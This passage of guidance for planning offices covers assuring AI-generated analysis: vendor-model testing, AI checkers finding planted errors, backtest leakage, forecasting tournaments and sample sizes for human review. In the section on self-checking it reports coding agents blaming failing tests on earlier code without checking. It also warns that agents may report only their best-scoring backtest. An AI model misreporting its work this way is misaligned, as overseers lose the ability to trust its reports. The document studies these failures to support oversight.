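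A team that buys a pre-trained model can't split the supplier's data into training and test sets, so it needs other cases with known answers. For a system that grades road damage from camera footage, engineers could grade 200 stretches of road without seeing the system's grades, and the assurer could then compare the two sets. She should count missed damage separately from false alarms, and include wet roads and night driving if the system will face them. The assurer also has to test the automatic checks. If an alarm is supposed to sound when a camera lens is dirty, she should give the system footage from a dirty lens.

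Vendors often withhold a model's code, data or method because these are commercially valuable. The Federal Reserve expects banks to apply the principles of good model management anyway. A bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and document any adjustments made to suit the bank. This guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but many of the same tests work on them because the tests need only inputs and outputs.

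| What the vendor withholds | What the assurer can still test | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Known answers, extreme inputs and repeated runs | Whether a fault affects cases that nobody tried |
| Training data | Performance on local cases that arose after the model's release | Whether older test cases were in the training data |
| Method | The effect of changing one input, and agreement with a simpler model | Why the output changes |
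| All access except the report | The stated inputs, and an independent estimate | Whether the reported figures came from the model at all |

An office has more power to negotiate access before it signs the contract. It could require a test account, notice of version changes, and permission for an outside expert to read the code in confidence. If the vendor refuses and the decision is major, the office could follow the AQuA Book's advice on high risks, which is to add new checks or, if that is impossible, to consider abandoning the approach or transferring the risk. An office that goes ahead anyway should make sure the commissioner fully understands the risk.

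### How many errors AI checkers find

AI systems can also open sources, read code and recalculate totals, so an assurer may want to give some of this work to a second system. Researchers test such systems by planting errors in documents and counting how many the systems report.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They tested twelve systems, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and their own system, Skepthical, which must retrieve cited papers and check numbers with code. The table gives the share of errors that some of these systems found in the astrophysics papers:

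| System and instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

How thoroughly Claude Code checked a paper depended heavily on its instructions. When asked in one sentence for a referee's report, it read the paper and replied. When given detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools wrote and ran 21 test scripts across the astrophysics papers, but it never retrieved a cited paper, although it had access to them. An assurer who asks an AI system to "check this report" therefore needs to look at its log to see what it opened and ran.

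Skepthical retrieved the papers but still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. Its most common failure on citations was never selecting the faulty claim for checking. An assurer could reduce this problem by giving the checker a complete list of claims and requiring an answer on each one.

Results on the machine-learning papers were better. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of all errors and 58% of the citation errors, even though it couldn't open the sources. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the better results partly to the models' familiarity with machine-learning research. A model is unlikely to be as familiar with a council's transport study, so the astrophysics results are probably the better guide for planning.

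For most of the systems, under 10% of what they flagged was a false alarm. Mathematical objections were wrong more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems, so an analyst who accepted every correction would have introduced new errors.

Weaker models and earlier tests produced lower scores. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two models with publicly available weights detected 12.1% of 145 planted errors, rising to 22.2% when they were instructed to verify claims. When the models were given only text, half of their reviews described figures the models hadn't received. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of errors that undermined a paper's main claims, with ten guesses per paper. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27% of the logical errors in 115 papers. It had noted some of the others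 in its working log but left them out of the final review. These tests used different papers and kinds of error, so the scores don't measure progress from one model to the next.

Two other tests are closer to planning analysis. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare the instructions for data-analysis tasks with the reference code and the marking scripts. Across 50 biology tasks, five models together identified 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found, for less than $15. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best model found all 12 and the worst found two. Many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500, which a person who knew the product might notice.

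Most of these errors were visible somewhere in the material the checker received. But in the worked example, the only sign of the deleted establishments in the agent's report was an average that didn't fit the number of establishments. A checker needs the original register to find the deleted establishments, as a human assurer does.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. In the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no relationship between the errors that Skepthical caught and those that Claude Code caught with detailed instructions, for both numerical and citation errors. If the two systems' detections are independent, together they would miss about 2% of the numerical errors and 39% of the citation errors.

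Tests in which models answer questions are less encouraging. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident in some of the same wrong answers.

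These results are compatible because pooling warnings is different from taking a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but the vote often selected a wrong answer instead. An assurer who collects every warning and checks each against the source can catch an error that only one system flagged. If she asks five systems whether the analysis is sound and accepts the majority view, she may accept a mistake that most of them share.

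Human and AI reviewers may also complement each other. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), they flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. This is a reason not to replace one with the other, although it doesn't show which raised the better points.

Asking an agent to check its own work is less promising. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that added features to software in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When a stage ended with a failing test, the agents usually claimed that the failure was unrelated to their work or predated it. They made this claim 321 times, but had first run the test on the original code to check in only 23 of those cases.

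### Does an AI check count as independent assurance?

As Section 1 explained, an AI check alone cannot meet the AQuA Book's requirement for a separate, accountable assurer. A system from another supplier provides useful independence because it may make different errors from the analyst's system, but a person still has to answer to the approver for anything it missed. If the analyst runs that system before handing over the work, its review is only part of the analyst's own testing.

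It is less clear how much of the work the assurer can delegate. Someone who only reads an AI system's list of findings and signs it has done little of the assurer's job. A reasonable minimum would be for the assurer to choose the checker, give it the original data and the commissioner's question, read its log, and confirm its findings herself. She should also open the citations herself, given how many citation errors the AI systems missed.

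An office can measure how well its AI checker works before relying on it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a deliberately sabotaged model to train its staff in assurance, and an office could test a checker in the same way. It might plant ten errors in a copy of an old forecast, including some deleted rows and a citation that doesn't support its claim. Ten errors are too few to give a precise detection rate, but if the checker finds only six, the office knows which kinds of error a person still has to look for.

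## How can an AI forecast be tested?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2046 against the actual figure until that year. The audit in Section 5 can establish that the code and data are sound, and the sensitivity tests in Section 4 show which assumptions matter most, but neither gives a council an estimate of how far off the forecast is likely to be. The best evidence of that is how well the same method has performed in the past. An analyst can check how large its errors were for past periods, whether a much simpler method would have done better, and how often outcomes fell inside the ranges it gave.

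### Backtests

In a backtest, the analyst withholds some past data from a model and has the model forecast it. Suppose an office has annual traffic counts from 2006 to 2025. The analyst fits a model to the counts up to 2015, forecasts 2016 to 2018 and compares the forecast with the real counts. One good result could be luck, so she repeats the test with the cutoff at 2016, 2017 and so on up to 2022. This is a rolling backtest, which Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe as widely accepted best practice. The example gives eight tests, but their forecast periods overlap. Three of them include the pandemic year of 2020, so together they show how the model performs in only one pandemic.

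At each cutoff, the model may use only what an analyst could have had at the time. If it needs the town's 2018 population to predict 2018 traffic, a test with a 2015 cutoff must supply the population forecast available in 2015. Supplying the real figure makes the traffic model look better than it would have been in use. Old data can also change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures. Population estimates that a statistics office revises after a census cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

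Agents add another risk because they can try forty versions of a model in an afternoon and report the one with the best backtest. The analyst should withhold the last few years of data from the agent until she has chosen a version, then test that version once on that data. She should also choose the test cases in advance. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 46% of the models compared could be made to look best by choosing four favourable datasets.

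### A simple rival

An analyst can tell little from an average error of 233 vehicles a day without knowing how large a simple method's error would have been. The usual simple methods are a no-change forecast, a continuation of the past trend and, for seasonal data, a repeat of last year's pattern.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) puts such comparisons on a common scale. It is the average size of the forecast's errors divided by the average size of the change from one period to the next in the data used to build the model. For seasonal data, the divisor is the average size of the change from the same point in the previous cycle.

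In an invented example, a junction carried 20,000, 20,400, 20,200, 20,800 and 21,000 vehicles a day over five years. The yearly changes were 400, 200, 600 and 200, so the divisor is 350. Three methods then forecast the next three years:

| | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Average error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 21,100 | 21,700 | 21,900 | | |
| AI model | 21,200 | 21,400 | 21,600 | 233 | 0.67 |
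| No change | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 567 | 1.62 |
| Past trend | 21,250 | 21,500 | 21,750 | 167 | 0.48 |

The trend line, which anyone could have drawn with a ruler, had a smaller error than the AI model. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the model's error was less than half that of the no-change forecast.

A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast is worse than assuming no change. The divisor measures changes over a single step, and most methods make larger errors further ahead, so a fair comparison uses other methods' scores on the same test. MASE can also become extremely large when the past data barely change. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested electricity forecasts on 47 series, and one almost constant series pushed two models' average scores to around a million. They removed it and also ranked the methods on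 each series separately so that no single series could decide the result.

### Probabilities and ranges

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a developer will start building this year. The Brier score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer starts, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the same system gave a 30% chance that a bus operator would withdraw a route, and the operator keeps it, that forecast scores 0.09. The system's average score is then 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25.

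The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100% (lower is better).

An average Brier score can still hide whether a forecaster has the skill an office needs. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the others scores about 0.10 and appears better, because lower scores are better. An office that cares about rare floods should therefore score its flood forecasts separately from its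 forecasts of planning appeals.

Planners can test forecasts that give a range by checking coverage, which is how often the outcome falls inside the range. Suppose an AI system gives 20 ranges, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 11 contain it, compared with an expected 16. If each range really had an 80% chance and the outcomes were independent, a result of 11 or lower would happen only about 1% of the time, so the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. A result of 14 would be much weaker evidence, because 14 or fewer would happen about 20% of the time.

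Coverage is much harder to interpret when the outcomes are not independent. If the 20 outcomes are traffic counts at 20 junctions in one town, a single recession could push most of them below their ranges in the same year. Coverage also has to be judged together with the width of the ranges, since a range from zero to a million vehicles will always contain the count.

### When the training data contain the answer

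A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about the years it is tested on. An analyst can ensure this for a regression, which uses only the data she gives it, but not for a model that a company has already trained on much of the internet. When she has a language model released in 2026 "forecast" house prices for 2021, its answer may come from newspaper reports of what happened.

A model told to ignore anything after 2020 can still draw on later information. Suppliers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in November 2023. They could not rule out a good guess, because the press had already discussed a November visit. Date limits on search tools are also unreliable. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages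 from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages may well have been old, but their ranking reflected later events.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2026 includes the question "Will the town open its bypass before 2040?" The question can have a known answer in 2026 only if the bypass has already opened, so a forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another revealed their answers this way.

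Pretrained time-series models have a similar weakness. Companies train these models on huge collections of numerical data so that the models can forecast a new series without further fitting. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the development of 22 such models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or adapt any of them. Copies of a dataset are hard to recognise because people rename and rescale them. *It's TIME* (2026) notes that a column of numbers also lacks the meaning that helps a reader recognise a copied passage of text.

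Even a council's unpublished counts may not provide a safe test, because information about them can leak into a model's training data through related series. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which researchers left the metro's ridership out of a model's training data but included bus, road and train figures from the test period. Use of these other services had risen and fallen with use of the metro. The model's average error on the metro was 248, compared with 439 for a version whose training data all stopped before the test. Meyer and colleagues also ran their own experiment on the 2020 stock market crash. Although only seven of the 484 training series carried the leaked information, the error up to the start of May was still about 12% lower.

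Even slight leakage can distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a trace of remembered information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving a forecast halfway to the truth has this effect in general.

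Zhang and Stadie show that a common check for leakage doesn't work. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events. A model's information is freshest around its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even without leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage, either.

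To measure leakage, researchers need a reference point outside the test. They can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged. A good backtest score may therefore be genuine, but few planning offices have enough scored forecasts to find out this way. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines language models that read central-bank statements, notes that even a national economic series is too short to compare accuracy with and without the suspect model.

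That work also uses a simpler test, in which the model is given only a date and asked about the outcome. A planner could similarly ask the model for the town's 2021 traffic without supplying any counts. An accurate answer would be a warning that the model may have learned the figure in training, although a guess that traffic fell in the pandemic could also produce one.

### Cleaner tests

The most reliable test uses outcomes that occur after the exact version of the model was released. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a firm limit on what the model knows, provided that the supplier doesn't add newer facts through hidden instructions. The system must also have no access to current web pages, but the analyst can give it a closed archive of dated documents if it needs to search. The test should include only questions that could have been settled by now, whichever way they turned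 out.

The right test also depends on what kind of AI forecast the office has:

| Kind of forecast | How information can leak | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Script that an agent writes and fits to local data | Revised data, or hindsight in the agent's choice of method | Rolling backtest on data as first published |
| Pretrained time-series model | The same series, or related ones from the same period | Local data from after the model's release |
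| Language model's own estimate | Reports of the outcome, or other people's forecasts | Forecasts recorded before the outcome |

The hindsight in the first row is easy to miss. An agent might write a script that uses only data from before 2015, but include home working as a factor because its training data cover the pandemic. The script could then pass a backtest with the help of a factor that an analyst working in 2015 would not have included.

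A stricter remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of forecasts of how polluting Nordic electricity will be over the next 96 hours, uses a scheduled program to issue each forecast while most of those hours are still to come. A planning office could have its AI system forecast next quarter's housing completions, save the forecast with the date and model version, and save the trend line's forecast in the same way. After two years it would have eight results that the AI system could not have produced from memory.

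Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested six pretrained models on data from 2026, when all six had already been released. The table gives the MASE of two of these models and two simple methods. The naive method repeats the last cycle, or the last value for the weekly data. Theta, a statistical method from 2000, combines a long-run trend with recent values.

| Data | Naive | Theta | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
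| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.44 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.41 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 2.42 |

Pretrained models won five of the seven groups of data in the full study. Theta ranked first on electricity, though some pretrained models were statistically tied with it, and no method could be distinguished from the naive one on exchange rates. The largest gain was on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the training data for the TimesFM family. None of those models was trained on the 2026 figures, but all were trained on years of similar data. Testing on a newer period therefore prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still benefit from having trained on the same kind of data. A planner can't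 assume that a model with good published scores will do as well on parking in a market town.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Live tournaments avoid most of these problems because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The two best-known tournaments compare AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records, called "superforecasters" in one of them.

ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from public datasets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions. These questions often concern one-off events, where an AI system's ability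 to search large amounts of data helps it less.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to later questions. It plans a new human round. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the benchmark tests many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the arithmetic is sound.

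The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and people forecast the same questions. An AI system won its seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best. In a separate series, Metaculus's ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. It doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, but AI systems have clearly improved a lot in a year. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals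 by mid-2027.

These results describe the best systems. A team of all 274 AI entrants in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. An office buying a forecasting product should therefore ask for that product's own record. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) gives the view of a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He regards the recent tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent comparisons, though he now thinks AI systems are close to human performance.

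### Why a short test can't vouch for a 20-year plan

The Metaculus cup covers about four months, and the longest forecast in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test covers eight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* observes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers lean towards the shortest horizons. Success on these questions is good evidence that an AI system can gather recent information and weigh it sensibly. A 20-year forecast depends less on recent information and more on slow changes in births, working habits or housing policy.

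Small errors in growth rates also compound. If a model assumes that traffic will grow by 1.5% a year and it grows by 1%, the forecast will be less than 0.2% too high after four months, an error too small for any traffic count to detect. After 20 years, the forecast will be about 10% too high.

Testing 20-year forecasts directly would require many 20-year periods, and few offices have the data. Sixty years of traffic counts contain only three that don't overlap. Leakage is also most severe for these forecasts, because any 20-year period with a known outcome had ended, or was within months of ending, when today's models were released. An analyst therefore can't run a long backtest on the language model's own judgement, but can still run one on a conventional model that an agent has built, subject to the problem of hindsight. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told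 the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. The newspaper adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

Most planning forecasts are also conditional. A council deciding whether to widen a road wants to know what traffic will be either way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are working on a new test.

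A correct conditional forecast may still mislead a council about cause and effect. Councils tend to widen roads where they already expect growth. A system could therefore be right that traffic will be higher if the council widens the road, even if the widening itself adds no traffic. The council will either widen the road or leave it as it is, so it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses.

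### The record that AI has to beat

Conventional forecasts also have errors, so a fair test of AI forecasts is whether their errors are smaller. Road traffic has one of the best records for this comparison. The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (NCHRP Report 934) assembled the largest known database comparing traffic forecasts with counts taken after the projects opened. It covers 1,291 projects in six US states and four European countries, according to the consultancy Kittelson.

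Traffic was on average about 6% lower than forecast, and the average miss in either direction was about 17%, according to summary slides from the National Academies. Both figures are percentages of the forecast, so a planner can apply them before a road opens. For a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, the average bias implies actual traffic of about 18,800, and the average miss is about 3,400. The 17% figure matters more for a single project, because lowering every forecast by 6% would correct the average but leave most of the individual misses.

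In any case, it isn't clear that planners should reduce forecasts by 6%. A 2005 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues of 183 road projects in 14 countries found the opposite bias, with traffic averaging 9.5% above forecast. The newer database also contains only roads that were built. If high forecasts help a road win approval, it will contain more overestimates than a sample of all forecasts would.

Accuracy seems to have improved. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) reports that the average miss was closer to 28% in the 1990s. It also reports that 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, so many of the errors would not have changed the number of lanes a road needed. Percentage errors were smaller on busier roads and over shorter periods. Results from earlier studies vary widely. The National Academies cite an Ohio study in which more than 2,000 forecasts were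 only slightly too high, and a Virginia study with a median error of about 40%.

A supplier that claims an average error of 15% for road forecasts therefore offers a modest improvement on the 17% baseline, and only if its test was clean and the roads it tested were similar. Neither figure applies to forecasts of school places or staffing. An office that keeps its old forecasts can calculate its own baseline by comparing them with what happened.

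### Monitoring a forecast in use

Once a council adopts a forecast, the early outcomes become a free test of it. The analyst should write down what she expects to see each year before the results arrive. In Section 4's invented example, an agent forecast that a town of 40,000 households would grow by 1.2% a year. A monitoring sheet for it might look like this:

| What the office watches | Expected range | When it reviews the forecast |
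|---|---|---|
| Households added in a year | 300 to 660 | Outside the range on the same side two years running, or below 100 once |
| Primary pupils per added household | 0.24 to 0.36 | Outside the range on the same side two years running |
| Version of the AI model | No change | Before the next run on a new version |

The two ranges are meant to hold 80% of outcomes. Even if the forecast is sound, about one year in five should fall outside, and the chance of at least one miss in ten years is about 89%. An office that reopened its plan after every miss would soon stop taking misses seriously. Two misses in a row on the same side are much rarer, at about 2% for any given pair of years, if misses are independent and equally likely on either side. Waiting for two such misses delays the response by a year or more when growth really has slowed, so the sheet also has a trigger for one extreme result.

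When a trigger goes off, the analyst first needs to know which part of the forecast failed. She can rerun the saved model with the real number of new homes instead of the predicted number. If it now gives the right number of pupils, the method is working and the housing assumption was wrong. If it is still wrong, the relationship between homes and pupils may have changed. That would be drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change from those in the data used to build it. For example, a model of office traffic built on 2015 data would overestimate commuting once staff began to work from home two days a week. The analyst might only need to refit the model to recent data, or she might need to add a factor for home working.

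Some apparent drift comes from changes in measurement. A new traffic counter may record cyclists that the old one missed, or a boundary change may move an estate into another ward. The council's decisions can also change the outcome. If it refuses permission for an estate because the forecast shows a shortage of school places, the shortage may never appear, but that doesn't mean the forecast was wrong. The monitoring record should therefore include any decisions that the forecast influenced.

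Before switching to a new version of the AI model, the office can run both versions on a fixed set of past cases and compare the errors. An improvement is only weak evidence that the new version forecasts better, because its training data may include the outcomes of those cases. A worse result is still a clear reason to delay the switch.

Finally, the whole forecast needs an expiry date, as its main assumptions do, and nobody may use it after that date. The date is usually much earlier than the year the forecast describes. The school forecast covers 20 years, but it must expire by the time its growth assumption does, on 30 June 2027 at the latest. An office might set an earlier date if the supplier plans to withdraw the model, because the analyst won't be able to rerun the forecast without it.

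When a forecast expires, the analyst should update the data, repeat the backtest and issue a new forecast rather than just extend the date, even if the result is the same. If a committee needs a figure before the new forecast is ready, a trend line with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty is safer than an expired forecast. The expiry date should appear beside the headline number as well as in the log, because other teams will copy the number into their own reports, probably without the log.

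## How much human checking is enough?

The audit in Section 5 could take an assurer days, and no office can spend that long on every output. The right amount of checking depends on how serious a mistake would be, how likely one is, and how many mistakes the reviewer would catch. Practice standards contain plenty of advice on seriousness and likelihood but very little on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

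Checking effort should vary widely because some errors would waste far more money than others. As a rough example, suppose a day of checking costs £600 and gives an assurer an even chance of finding a serious error if there is one. If a school forecast has a 20% chance of containing an error that would waste £2 million, a day of checking saves £200,000 on average. For an internal memo with the same chance of an error that would waste £300 of staff time, the average saving is £30, which justifies a quick check at most. Planners rarely know these figures, so regulators and professional bodies use broad risk categories instead.

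### Matching effort to risk

The Government Analysis Function treats risk as a combination of the effect of an error and its likelihood, which an analyst can plot on a grid called a risk matrix. Analysts can seldom do much about the effect, because a wrong forecast of school places will be expensive whoever made it, but extra checks make an error less likely to reach the decision.

The AQuA Book lists ten factors for deciding how much assurance is appropriate. An analysis needs more assurance if an error could do serious financial, legal or political damage, if it will significantly affect the public, or if the decision rests on it alone. Complex or untried methods also need more. An analysis that many teams will use, such as a population projection, may need more too, even if each decision it supports looks minor. When a team runs the same analysis again, the assurer can concentrate on the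 version, the data and the settings.

Most AI-generated analysis warrants less confidence for now because the techniques are new. Confidence should grow as analysts test a technique repeatedly, but a new version of the model undoes some of that progress.

For a low risk, the planned checks are enough. For a medium risk, the team should add checks, and it needs the commissioner's agreement to accept the risk. High risks need the stronger measures described in Section 5. Checks build on each other, so a complex analysis that gets an outside review still needs the analyst's own tests. If there isn't time for every check, the team should start with the riskiest areas and tell the commissioner what risks remain.

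SR 26-2, the guidance for US banks, separates a model's materiality (Section 3) from its inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. For a planner, a forecast's materiality might depend on how many homes are based on it and whether it supports a statutory plan or a newsletter. A simple model can therefore be highly material. The Federal Reserve suggests that a bank may only need to identify immaterial models, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that could make them material.

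The guidance also covers the combined risk from several models, which a planning office could easily overlook. Suppose an agent produces forty small parking estimates that all use the same car ownership rate. None of them matters much alone, but if the rate is wrong, all forty are wrong.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners has four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with examples:

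| Tier | Typical profile | Example from banking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with little or no human control; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve the output before use; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
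| 4, low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data; fully under human control | General questions from staff |

The framework has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). If a planning office borrowed the tiers, a housing forecast would never reach the top one, which describes systems that act, even though a council can't easily undo an estate built in the wrong place. The OCC (2026) also lists the degree of human oversight among the grounds for classifying a use, alongside the consequences of failure and how much agency the bank hands over. An office could therefore rate a use as moderate partly because a person approves each output, even if nobody has measured that reviewer's accuracy.

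### Three planning outputs on the scale

The table places three invented outputs on the OCC's scale, according to the decision that each one informs.

| Output | Use | If it is wrong | Closest tier | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page memo on a new national policy | Background reading for the planning team | Staff lose an hour or two | 4 | A colleague spends 20 minutes comparing it with the policy |
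| 5,000 residents' comments, sorted into support, objection and neutral | A table in a committee report | The committee misjudges local opinion, but officers can correct the table before the vote | 3 | Counts of comments before and after sorting, a random sample and a targeted sample |
| 20-year forecast of school places | Main evidence for building a school | The town pays for an empty school or runs out of places | 2 | Full audit, backtest, outside review and formal sign-off |

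The memo keeps its low rating only while it stays within the team. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's warning that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "decision-relevant". If a planner pastes a paragraph of the memo into a committee report, that paragraph needs the same checks as the rest of the report. A line at the top of the memo stating its permitted use would at least warn the planner.

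### Sampling when there are too many outputs to read

The volume of outputs can also affect how closely people need to be involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). No one can study 5,000 sorted comments as carefully as a single forecast, and the RICS standard for surveyors accepts this. When a firm uses AI to automate outputs or produce them in large numbers, Pullinger and Rowlands consider a written reliability decision for each one generally neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those nobody examined.

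The standard doesn't specify how many outputs to sample or how often. A firm that checked three random outputs once a year could claim to have followed it, but would struggle to defend that choice to a client who had lost money.

A firm can calculate a more defensible number. Suppose a share *p* of the outputs is wrong and the reviewer recognises a share *d* of the errors put in front of her. The chance that a randomly chosen output is wrong and that she notices is *p* × *d*. The chance that one check finds nothing is therefore 1 − *pd*, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is:

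1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer never misses an error, 149 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half the errors, she needs 299. The table gives the number of checks for other values, again with 95% confidence.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Reviewer recognises all errors | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 119 |
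| 2% | 149 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | 2,396 |

Dividing 3 by *pd* gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do in a meeting.

A clean sample doesn't prove that all the outputs are correct. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing in 149 checks, the error rate is probably below 2%, but 2% of 5,000 comments is 100 mistakes. The same result is much weaker evidence if the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, because she would find nothing in 149 checks about 22% of the time even if 2% of the outputs were wrong. When she finds errors, the office should allow for the ones she missed. Three errors found in 300 checks would suggest about six actual errors, or a rate of 2%.

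The formula assumes the reviewer draws the sample at random from the full list, and that the list is much longer than the sample. It also assumes the error rate stays the same over the period, so a new model version requires a new sample. Its least realistic assumption is that every error is equally easy to recognise. A reviewer may notice every comment filed under the wrong street but miss most of the sarcastic comments that the system recorded as support.

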